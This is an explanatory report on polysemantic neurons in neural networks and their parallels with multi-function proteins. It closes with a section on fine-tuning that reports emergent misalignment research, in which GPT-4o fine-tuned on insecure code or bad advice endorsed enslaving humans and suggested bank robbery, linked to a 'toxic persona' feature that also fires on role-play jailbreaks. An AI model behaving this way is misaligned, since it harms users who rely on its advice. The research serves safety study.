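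These results weaken the argument that neurons are too mixed up to be useful, but they don't measure how many jobs each neuron does. A neuron in the verb circuit could do something unrelated on text from a cookery book. For instance, one neuron that promoted the answer "Austin" was automatically described as responding to words ending in "un".

### The cat-and-car neuron

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who helped make the example famous, now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. The Chinese journalist 高 (2026) describes the new reading in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. In this reading, the neuron detects V shapes, including foxes' pointed faces, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat, while round shapes, such as balls and wheels, suppress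 it.

The earlier mistake came partly from using an algorithm to build the image that activated a neuron most strongly. The training data had so many pictures of cats and dogs that the algorithm tended to add whiskers and fur even when the neuron didn't need them. Cammarata's team kept the search closer to the way real images activate the network, and looked for images that suppressed the neuron. The flames and water jets are good evidence for the new reading because they have the V shape but look nothing like a cat or a car.

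Cammarata has also reinterpreted the example that introduced many researchers to superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car in a combination of neurons, for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination. He says the "dog" neurons respond to things that face the camera and look the same on both sides, as dogs and cars do in many photographs. He knows of no other published circuit of the kind he and Olah thought they had found.

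He attributes most of the remaining confusion in InceptionV1 to its design. He found 99–100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret in a version with newer architectural features but the same size and training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller networks had neurons for broader categories, such as cars in general, while larger ones had separate neurons for different kinds of car.

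In a more extreme test, he cut one layer of the original network from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained it. All ten were interpretable, and one detected curves at different angles that ten separate neurons had previously covered. This is some evidence against the idea that networks mix unrelated features when they have too few neurons. But the toy models predict sharing mainly for features that are rare and still worth storing, and curves are common in photographs. A network with too few neurons can also drop features, which would leave its neurons easy to interpret.

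### The estimate for a language model

In many current language models, each neuron multiplies two sums of its inputs, one of which acts as a gate, so its activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. Unlike the ReLU neurons described earlier, these neurons can therefore subtract their output direction as well as add it. Cammarata counts the two signs separately and calls each one a pole of the neuron.

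In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. In the small samples he examined more closely, about 97% of poles were not arbitrary mixtures, judged by their strong activations.

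The three groups add up to about 100%, so any pole with two unrelated jobs must be among the 2–4% that nobody understands. The estimate doesn't distinguish these poles from ones with a single, obscure job. It may also miss some neurons that do unrelated jobs, because if a neuron's positive and negative poles respond to unrelated things, they count as two poles with one job each. Cammarata calls the number a broad pointer and says he included it because early readers wanted at least a rough figure.

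### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends from its first job to a neighbouring one, and from that to another. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then also responded to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". 高 relays an illustration in which a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers might extend to other yellow things, to round things, to dogs in flower fields and eventually to broccoli.

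Someone who saw only the two ends of such a chain would probably call the neuron polysemantic. But almost any two things can be connected in enough steps, so a plausible chain drawn afterwards is weak evidence that a neuron's jobs are related. Watching the neuron during training gives much better evidence. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 and followed the least interpretable neurons he could find, and he reports that they came to respond to things reasonably close to what they already responded to. Correctly predicting what a neuron will respond to next would be more convincing still.

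The neuron could have more than one job even if the chain is well documented. Responding to "iy" and to "do it yourself" could each lower the loss in different texts, and training could preserve both responses as a result. Recursive generalization would then explain how the neuron acquired its second job.

A small calculation suggests why training might give one neuron unrelated jobs. Bricken and colleagues considered a single on-off neuron and four equally likely inputs, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, and its loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but the loss falls to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, even though A and B are unrelated and there is no superposition.

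If A and B are followed by the same token, a neuron that fires for both gives a loss of ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35, while one that fires for A and C still gives 0.69. Training should therefore favour grouping inputs that lead to similar outputs, which fits Cammarata's account. But when an input has no such partner, grouping it with an unrelated one is still better than leaving it on its own. Bricken's group also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still weren't cleanly interpretable.

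### Strong activations and modes

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), a Goodfire paper with Cammarata as a co-author, reports more systematic measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

They first ablated the weakest 92.2% of activations across the experts' neurons each time the model ran, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on later computations came from the top 3% and bottom 3% of its activation range, so they concentrated on these.

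They then traced which earlier parts of the model caused each strong activation and which later parts used it. They grouped activations with similar causes and effects into "modes". Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal importance. One neuron, for example, had a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for "Tornado". The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

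AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only a neuron's description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. Using the descriptions, a model could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

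The ablation and the simulation are strong evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses. The 95% figure is weaker evidence about polysemanticity. A passage about Colorado is easy to tell from random text, and a description that left out the "Tornado" mode would do almost as well. A description can also list several modes, so a neuron with two unrelated jobs could pass all these tests.

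### The neuron that adds "John"

A neuron's output can be simpler than its inputs suggest. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that becomes active both on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel (John). In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the token "John". An automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention the name.

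Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, used the J-lens, an interpretability tool, to interpret the direction each neuron adds. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Neurons' outputs also kept roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. Facts were more spread out, since making a model get one wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

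The 1% is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one use, and the 99% can't be compared with Cammarata's 90%. A neuron always adds the same direction or its opposite, so counting its uses by output combines uses that counting by input would separate. The "John" neuron has at least two unrelated jobs if they are counted by input, but only one, suggesting a name, if they are counted by its output in these two cases.

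A companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests such readings in practice. Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples but generally better than keyword searches, so the readings evidently carry useful information.

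### What counts as one job

A neuron can seem more mixed than it is if you look only at its inputs. Cammarata mentions a neuron for the *Titanic* that also seemed to have unrelated jobs. Often it was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The analysis tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

Neurons also seem to have more jobs when a study includes weak activations rather than only the strongest. The *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Leaving out weak activations is reasonable if they hardly affect the model, as Tigges and colleagues' ablation suggests. But a 2.9% rise in average loss could hide a large effect on rare kinds of text.

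The answer also depends on how finely the observer divides concepts. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which has one job if the concept is "mammal" and two if each species is a separate concept. In ResNet50, clock faces and combination locks have a similarity that is easy to miss, since both are round dials with marks around the edge, but this does not explain the response to birds.

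Words with several meanings, such as "bank", cause a similar problem. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* measured how many neurons respond very differently to different senses of the same word. In the 12-layer models it tested, including GPT-2 and BERT, fewer than 1% of the neurons in every layer did. The other neurons don't necessarily mix the senses, since many may not respond to the word at all.

Cammarata argues that the exact count matters little, and that the reason things share a neuron matters more. But the count does matter to a researcher who wants to change one behaviour without affecting another. Ablating the "John" neuron could affect answers about both software and scripture, even if there is a sensible reason for the overlap.

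### Do larger models become simpler?

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) extended Goodfire's ablation test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, they measured how many neurons per token they had to keep to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which run every neuron on every token, larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

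| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number of neurons in that share rose 20-fold. Part of this rise may come from the test, because larger models usually have a lower loss, and 2.9% of a lower loss is a smaller absolute allowance.

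Tigges and colleagues also report that their 7.8% figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B excludes the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which they left untouched. Counting its neurons raises the share kept under their rule to about 18%. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same loss.

The router may also explain some of the neurons' apparent selectivity. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the experts' neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens the router sent them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. The group has not repeated this check on the Goodfire model.

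None of this measures how many jobs each neuron does. A larger model could use more neurons on each token because it represents more about the text, even if each neuron does only one job. The group plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

### The dispute over Cammarata's essay

The essay received both excited praise and sharp criticism. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, lists three objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work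 interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

Tigges and colleagues' paper, which appeared about three weeks later, answers part of Potts's criticism because its ablations and predictions give much stronger evidence than a hunch. Hilton's objection is harder to answer. Even if every neuron had one clear job, a researcher would still have to work out how hundreds of thousands of them combine on a single token. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

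Another objection is that the results may depend on the texts used in the tests. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether they would hold for gibberish, new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). Safety researchers need explanations that work in such cases because unexpected behaviour is likely to appear there. Researchers could also miss a neuron's second job if their sample lacks the texts that trigger it.

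Even if most neurons do only one job, superposition could be common elsewhere in the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, the list of numbers for each token that every layer adds to. Linsefors argues that the need for compression is much greater there, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Linsefors also cites a method from Goodfire that splits a model's weights into working components. When it was applied, the neuron layers had fewer active components than neurons, whereas a layer that computed with superposition should have more.

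## Where shared proteins and shared neurons match and where they differ

Whether the "John" neuron has one job or two depends on whether researchers count what it adds or what activates it. The same question comes up with proteins, and biologists have stricter rules for answering it. Researchers can apply those rules to neurons only after working out which part of a network corresponds to which part of a cell.

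### Earlier comparisons with biology

Most published parallels to polysemantic neurons are with the brain. Neuroscientists use the term "mixed selectivity" for brain cells that respond to combinations of task variables, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) lists it as a parallel to polysemanticity. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that a 1981 paper by Hinton had already discussed the possibility that one unit might respond to several features.

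Chris Olah briefly compared polysemantic neurons with pleiotropic genes in *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), a blog note he calls speculative. He suggested that the comparison might offer lessons. Pleiotropy is a loose match, because all of a gene's effects may follow from one function. Moonlighting proteins and gene sharing are closer, because the protein itself has two functions. No published work seems to compare them with polysemantic neurons, so the analysis here is this report's own.

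One biological study uses almost the same mathematics as interpretability research. In *Sparse dictionary learning recovers pleiotropy from human cell fitness screens*, Pan, Kwon and colleagues (2021) used data from experiments that disabled genes one at a time in 675 cancer cell lines and measured the change in cell numbers. Their algorithm described the effect of each of 2,921 genes as a weighted sum of up to four entries from a dictionary of 220 inferred functions, much as a sparse autoencoder describes activations. Among the genes that the algorithm described reasonably well, 53% had a weight of at least 0.25 on two or more functions.

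That figure can't serve as an estimate of moonlighting. The algorithm split the effect of disabling *SHOC2* mainly between two functions, one that matters in cells with *KRAS* mutations and one that matters in cells with *NRAS* mutations. But those two genes are closely related, and the SHOC2 protein may do the same thing for both. The figure also depends on the threshold. The protein KAT2A belongs to two different complexes, but its weights on them were 1 and 0.2, so the second would not have counted. The method also could not have found superposition, because Pan and colleagues required the dictionary to have fewer functions than there were cell lines.

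### Which parts correspond

| | Proteins | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| What several jobs share | a gene and its protein | a neuron, or the dimensions of a layer |
| What controls when it acts | regulatory DNA and the cell's transcription factors | input weights, including the gate |
| What controls its effect | the amino acid sequence | output weights |
| What tells the jobs apart | tissue, location, shape, bound molecule | other features of the text, the sign of the activation, the later layers that read the output |
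| What sharing costs | a compromise in the sequence | a compromise in the weights, plus interference |
| How sharing begins | in crystallins, with a change in regulation | with a chance overlap, growth from an existing response, or pressure to compress |
| How sharing can end | duplication and specialisation, or loss of one job | loss of one response, or separate neurons in a wider model |

The most useful correspondence is between a promoter and a neuron's input weights. A promoter determines which cells express a gene and how strongly, but not which protein the gene encodes. A neuron's input weights determine which texts activate it, while its output weights determine the direction it adds. A change to the promoter or the input weights can therefore give the gene or neuron a new use without changing the protein or the direction.

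A gene also has much clearer boundaries than most functional units in a network. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) began by treating circuits as units of selection, rather like genes, and came to think the deeper problem was saying where one circuit ends. A single neuron has obvious boundaries, but the circuit for verb agreement in Llama needed about 200 neurons.

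### One product in two contexts

The duck makes the same lactate dehydrogenase in its heart and its lens. The "John" neuron likewise adds the same direction whether the text is about the password cracker John the Ripper or the Gospel of John. In both cases the old use continues, and what the protein or direction contributes depends on its surroundings.

But the match is imperfect. The enzyme has different effects in the two tissues, because its active site matters in the heart and its bulk matters in the lens. The neuron makes "John" more likely in both texts, so it doesn't moonlight under MoonProt's rule against counting the same job in two places.

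A closer match to an enzyme crystallin would be a neuron whose single output had two separate uses. Suppose a neuron adds the direction (0.6, 0.8), one later layer reads only the first number, and another reads only the second. Each layer would use a different property of the same output, as the heart and the lens do with the same protein. Researchers would have to trace what reads the neuron's output to find such a case, because a list of the texts that activate the neuron would not show how its output is used.

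*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes "faceted" neurons from polysemantic ones, a distinction similar to that between promiscuity and moonlighting in proteins. A faceted neuron responds to different things with a shared meaning, such as knives, forks and spoons, while a polysemantic neuron responds to things without one, such as dice and poetry. The paper acknowledges that "shared meaning" is subjective. Biologists can physically test whether two reactions use the same pocket. The nearest test for a neuron is whether the same earlier parts of the network cause both responses and the same later parts use them. Tigges and colleagues sorted activations into modes in roughly this way.

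Without such a test, overlap between contexts proves little. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared the most active 30% of GPT-2's neurons on favourable and unfavourable film reviews from the IMDB dataset and found an overlap of more than 60%. The paper takes this as a high degree of polysemanticity. But two random sets of that size would overlap by 30% on average, and the reviews' shared subject could explain some of the rest. Heart and liver cells also have thousands of active genes in common, mostly because both need the same basic chemistry.

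### One part with two modes

Aconitase changes shape when iron runs short and then binds RNA instead of citrate. A neuron's weights stay fixed while the model runs, so it can't change in the same way, but its activation can change sign. In many current models, this gives a neuron two outputs that cannot occur at once on the same token. This is the best match for aconitase, although a neuron's two outputs must be exact opposites and aconitase's two functions are not.

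The modes that Tigges and colleagues describe often work differently. If the "Colorado" and "Tornado" modes in their example both use positive activations, the neuron adds the same direction in each, so whatever distinguishes the modes lies in the rest of the network. Phosphoglucose isomerase is a better comparison for such a neuron than aconitase, because its effect depends on whether it meets sugar inside a cell or a receptor on the outside of one.

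### Several contents in one space

Superposition has no good counterpart in any single protein, because a protein with two jobs does not store two messages that something later has to separate.

Crystallins in a mixture resemble features that share a neuron in that they all contribute to one value, the refractive index. But many different mixtures give the same index, so the individual amounts can't be recovered from it, and the eye doesn't need to recover them.

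The sense of smell is a much better case. Humans have about 400 kinds of odour receptor protein but can distinguish far more odours. Each kind of receptor responds to many molecules, each molecule activates several kinds, and the brain identifies the odour from the pattern of active receptors. Mixtures are harder to identify, as expected if the patterns interfere. But each receptor uses one binding site and sends one kind of signal, so it is promiscuous rather than moonlighting.

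Gene regulation has a similar structure. Piatigorsky describes how different tissues control αB-crystallin through combinations of regulatory elements, some shared between tissues and some specific to the lens. Ten factors that are each on or off could in principle distinguish 1,024 kinds of cell. This works partly because a cell has only one identity at a time. If a cell had two identities at once, one marked by factors A and B and the other by C and D, it would have all four factors and could also look like a cell marked by A and C.

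In both examples, a set of proteins carries the overlapping patterns, and each protein may have only one function. Superposition is likewise a property of a whole layer rather than of one neuron. Enzyme crystallins are therefore evidence about how one part acquires a second use, but very little evidence about how many features a layer can hold.

### What sharing costs and what it can add

A compromise in a protein's sequence makes the protein less effective even if its two jobs never happen in the same cell, whereas interference between two features matters mainly when both are active together. But neurons also face this kind of compromise, because their weights are the same for every text. In the one-neuron example from Bricken and colleagues, the inputs A and B never occurred together, yet a neuron that fired for both could add only one direction, so its output could not indicate which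 token came next.

Word vectors show such a compromise in a form that can be calculated. Older language models gave each word a single vector, whatever it meant in a particular sentence. Shi and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Sanjeev Arora and others that, under a simple model of how text arises, the vector of a word with several meanings is roughly the average of the vectors for its meanings, weighted by frequency. If "bank" refers to money three times as often as to rivers, then

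**v**(bank) ≈ ¾ **v**(money) + ¼ **v**(river).

The best compromise for a protein with two jobs was also a weighted mean, but the two original values can't be recovered from a single number such as 3.5. A vector with hundreds of entries preserves much more information. Arora's group recovered a word's separate meanings from its vector using sparse coding, which sparse autoencoders build on. A network can therefore sometimes separate what has been averaged together, which would be impossible for a single property of a protein.

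Research on the brain suggests that mixing can also be useful in itself. Let F be 1 for French text and 0 otherwise, let D be 1 if the text mentions a dog, and suppose a later neuron should respond when exactly one of them is true. No weighted sum of F and D with a single threshold can do this. Adding a mixed neuron B = max(0, F + D − 1), which is active only when both are true, makes it easy:

F + D − 2B = 0, 1, 1, 0

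for texts with neither, only French, only a dog, and both. According to Shi and colleagues, Rigotti and others found in 2013 that neurons in the prefrontal cortex mix task variables in a way that makes many more such distinctions possible than a simulated population of unmixed neurons did.

The same mixing can make the original variables harder to recover. In simulations by Orhan and Ma in 2015, mixing reduced accuracy more than either halving the neurons' responsiveness or doubling their relative noise did. These results don't carry over directly to superposition, because every variable in the simulations had a value on every trial. Most features of text are absent most of the time, so a threshold can remove much of the interference.

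Among the proteins, aconitase comes closest to benefiting from the combination itself, because having both jobs in one molecule lets the iron in its active site control which job it does. Enzyme crystallins show no comparable benefit. Piatigorsky takes them as a warning that a gene may have important roles nobody has recognised, which anyone planning gene therapy should consider. Anyone ablating a neuron should consider the same possibility.

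### Lack of room or availability

Availability explains enzyme crystallins better than lack of room, the standard explanation of superposition. A change in gene regulation could put an existing enzyme to use in the lens while it kept its original function elsewhere. A separate gene would add very little to a bird genome, which has about a billion base pairs. Most cells would barely express the extra gene, and the lens would have to make the same amount of protein from either copy.

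Another possible explanation is economy. *Exploring tradeoffs in pleiotropy and redundancy using evolutionary computing* treats pleiotropy as the opposite of redundancy and argues that its efficiency gives organisms an advantage. That may be true of some systems, but the duck saves very little by having one lactate dehydrogenase gene, rather than two, for its heart and lens.

This contrast is between recruited enzymes and superposition, not between biology and neural networks in general. Neurons can also come to share features because of what was available when training began. With *n* features that each start out strongest on a random one of *m* neurons, the expected number of pairs that start on the same neuron is

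*n*(*n* − 1) / 2*m*.

For 256 features, this gives about 128 pairs in a layer of 256 neurons but only 4 in a layer of 8,192. If neurons are shared for lack of room, sharing should instead stop once there is a neuron for every feature, here at 256. Researchers could train networks of many widths on the same small task and see whether sharing stops near that point or fades gradually beyond it. They would need to know the features in advance, which rules out most language models.

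Evidence from larger networks is less direct. Cammarata found broader categories in smaller image classifiers, which is evidence against lack of room as the main cause of polysemantic neurons there, unless rare features dropped out.

Mixture-of-experts models offer another test. Elhage and colleagues reasoned that if a network spent computation only on the neurons it used for each input, dedicated neurons would need no more computation than shared ones, and superposition would be less useful. Genomes are similar, since a silent gene uses almost none of a cell's resources. Mixture-of-experts models are closer to this condition than dense models, so they should have less superposition. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction. In Cammarata's preliminary audits, mixture-of-experts and dense models looked roughly similar, which is mild evidence that saving room was not the main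 reason for sharing in either.

### Mutation and gradient descent

A regulatory mutation can greatly increase one gene's activity in one tissue without changing the rest of the genome, whereas a step of gradient descent changes every weight with a nonzero gradient. Even so, the equations for a single neuron describe a process surprisingly like recruitment.

Take a ReLU neuron with inputs *x*ᵢ, activation *a* and output direction **u**. Let **g** be the list of slopes for the numbers it adds to, so that **u** · **g** is negative when more of the neuron's existing output would lower the loss. If the neuron is active, one training step of size η makes these changes:

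change in input weight *i* = −η (**u** · **g**) *x*ᵢ

change in output weights = −η *a* **g**

If the neuron is inactive, neither changes. With a step size of 0.1, **u** · **g** = −2 and *x*ᵢ = 1, the input weight rises by 0.2, and the neuron responds more strongly the next time that input appears.

A neuron learns to respond more strongly to a new input when it is already at least slightly active on that input and its existing output happens to help. Enzymes became crystallins under similar conditions. Some were already present in the lens, and their existing properties happened to suit it.

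The second equation shows that as soon as a neuron begins to respond to a new input, training also starts to move its output direction to reduce the loss on that input. Only further examples of the old use pull it back, so the direction becomes a compromise between the two uses. A promoter mutation, by contrast, doesn't alter the protein's sequence, and later mutations in the sequence arise regardless of whether they help the lens. An enzyme can therefore work in the lens for a long time with its old sequence.

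A gradient step changes many weights, so a new ability is likely to spread over many neurons, as facts did in the model that Shone and Dunlap studied. In a lens, by contrast, a single recruited enzyme can make up 10% or more of the protein. Searching a network for the one neuron that gained a new function may therefore be the wrong approach, even when that function draws on existing parts of the network.

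### Copying a gene and copying a neuron

Gene duplication can copy a whole gene along with its regulatory DNA. Ordinary training doesn't add copies of neurons, because the number of neurons is fixed from the start. The closest natural equivalent is redundancy. Olah suggests, with low confidence, that many neurons begin by detecting similar things, then one does it best and the others shift to different tasks. This would resemble specialisation after gene duplication, except that the similar neurons arose separately rather than by copying.

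Developers can copy a neuron deliberately. They give two neurons the original's input weights and half of its output weights each, and the network's results stay the same:

*a***u** = *a*(½**u**) + *a*(½**u**).

Two identical copies of a neuron have identical gradients, so gradient descent changes them in the same way and they never specialise unless something makes them differ, such as a little added noise. Gene copies diverge much more easily, because a mutation usually changes only one of them.

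Sparse upcycling avoids this problem. Developers copy a trained layer of neurons several times to make the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, then continue training. The router sends different tokens to different experts, so the copies receive different training and can specialise. This is probably the method for changing networks that most resembles gene duplication, although it copies thousands of neurons at once.

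Another approach divides neurons without copying them. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which Kong and others split each neuron into several with fewer connections, keeping the total number of non-zero weights the same. On small logical tasks, polysemanticity fell and accuracy rose, with the largest gains where there were the most features per neuron. This looks like relief from adaptive conflict. However, random splits worked nearly as well as planned ones, so the gain seems to come from having fewer features in each neuron rather than from separating particular features.

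Larger models often have several specific neurons or features where smaller models have a single general one. Olah considered comparing this to whole-genome duplication but thought the analogy was weak because no duplication event takes place. The small and large models are also usually trained separately, so the specific neurons don't descend from the general one, unlike the duck's δ1 and δ2 chains, which descend from one ancestral gene.

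### Recursive generalization and recruitment

Cammarata's recursive generalization resembles recruitment more than superposition. Growth starts from a neuron that already works, the neuron can keep its old response, and neurons don't need to be scarce. Growth should also be local, because under the first training equation a ReLU neuron can extend only to inputs that already activate it. The smoother activation functions in current language models loosen this restriction but don't remove it.

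Recruitment of enzymes can be local in a similar sense, when a gene already active in one tissue is recruited in another with similar transcription factors. This may have happened with μ-crystallin, whose gene is also active in the retina. A neuron can likewise come to respond to an input that shares features with those it already detects. The Colorado neuron's "Tornado" mode might have begun this way, because the two words end alike, though this is a guess.

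Shared proteins and shared neurons are less alike in how their jobs relate to each other. Bending light is unrelated to breaking down sugar, whereas "diy" and "do it yourself" mean the same thing. A chain of closely related responses is more like an enzyme family that gradually comes to work on different molecules. Recruitment is also somewhat arbitrary, as superposition is. Cammarata points out that under superposition a network could combine features in many almost equally good ways, so we would learn almost nothing from the combination it used. Wistow reached a similar conclusion about which protein a lens recruits.

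Biologists learned how arbitrary that choice was by comparing related animals, such as the guinea pig and the coypu. Interpretability researchers could similarly train the same network from many random starting points. If superposition or chance overlap explains a neuron's second job, the feature that shares the neuron should often differ between runs, whereas if recursive generalization explains it, the second job should usually be close to the first, even when the details change.

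## How fine-tuning puts an existing representation to a new use

Biologists have to reconstruct an enzyme's ancestor from living relatives to work out how the enzyme became a crystallin. Researchers who study fine-tuning usually still have the base model, so they can run the same text through it and the fine-tuned model to check whether a new behaviour depends on something the base model already had.

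Fine-tuning could give an existing direction a new use by changing when the direction is active, much as a new promoter changes which cells make an enzyme. It could also leave the direction's activity unchanged and alter how later layers use it. There is some evidence for both.

### Backtracking in a reasoning model

Reasoning models are language models fine-tuned to work through a problem in writing before answering. They often backtrack, writing something like "Wait" or "Hmm" before dropping one line of thought and trying another. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this behavior in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model made by fine-tuning the open model Llama-3.1-8B.

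They collected 300 samples of the reasoning model's writing and had another model, GPT-4o, mark where it backtracked. They then gave the same text to the base model, recorded its activations at layer 10 shortly before each backtrack, and computed a direction:

**v** = average activations before backtracking − average activations overall

The best positions for taking the direction were about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack, usually near the start of the preceding sentence. A direction taken from the word "Wait" itself might have represented little more than that word.

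Adding **v** to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack much more often. Adding it to the base model, from which it was derived, did not make that model backtrack. Ward and colleagues also computed the direction from the reasoning model's own activations. This second version worked about as well on the reasoning model and also failed on the base model, so a poor version of the direction alone doesn't explain the base model's failure.

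The two versions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions after scaling both to length 1, so it is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For random directions in this model's 4,096-dimensional space, it would nearly always be within 0.05 of zero. The two versions are clearly related, though we would expect some similarity between two closely related models processing the same text. The square of 0.74 is about 0.55, so only a little over half of one version's squared length lies along the other, and fine-tuning may have added some of the rest.

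The researchers compared **v** with five other ways of disturbing the activations, including random noise and a direction for deductive steps. Noise alone made "Wait" noticeably more common, but **v** had a much larger effect than any of the five. **v** also did not directly promote words like "wait" and "but" in the output. Some part of the reasoning model's later layers must therefore turn the direction into backtracking, and the base model either lacks that part or doesn't connect it to the direction.

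This looks like the case imagined earlier, in which another part of the model starts using an existing signal. Nobody has identified the direction's original use, so nobody can say whether that use continues. The direction is active in a great many contexts, often with no backtracking nearby, and the model sometimes backtracks without it. Ward and colleagues suspect that it is one of several signals the model combines. Their experiment covered only one reasoning model, and they present it mainly as an existence proof.

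### Emergent misalignment and the toxic persona

In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including answers in favor of enslaving humans. They called this emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training on incorrect advice can cause broad misalignment, as training on bad code does. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight subjects other than code, such as health, law and car maintenance, and saw the effect every time. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Correct advice on the same subjects had no such effect. A version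 of GPT-4o without safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect isn't simply safety training wearing off.

Reinforcement learning also produced broad misalignment. A grader gave high scores to inaccurate answers, but the training examples contained no bad answers for the model to copy. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues took the result as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

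They looked for that representation by training a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. They ran the model on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and picked the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these features and kept the ten that most strongly produced misaligned answers while making no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

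The most effective of the ten was the "toxic persona" feature. In pretraining text, it activates most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks in which the user asks the model to play a character. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Its activity also rose more in every misaligned model in the comparison than in any aligned one.

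Wang and colleagues' explanation fits the training equations for a neuron, under which a response grows if its effect already lowers the loss. A persona feature for disreputable speakers should make bad advice more likely on any subject. Strengthening it would therefore lower the loss on nearly all of the 6,000 examples, while strengthening a feature for one particular mistake about brakes would help on only a few. Because the persona feature isn't tied to a subject, it also affects answers to questions outside the training data.

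This is comparable to a change in the regulation of a crystallin gene. The feature originally helped the model predict what unpleasant characters would write, and after fine-tuning it is also active when the model writes its own answers as an assistant. Its effect on the text seems much the same in both settings. A protein that does the same job in two places doesn't count as moonlighting, and by that rule neither does the feature. The feature probably still has its old use, since the fine-tuning was brief, but showing this would require testing the fine-tuned model on ordinary text about such characters.

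No single feature matched the pattern of misbehaviour in any of the fine-tuned models. Several of the nine features besides the toxic persona concern sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

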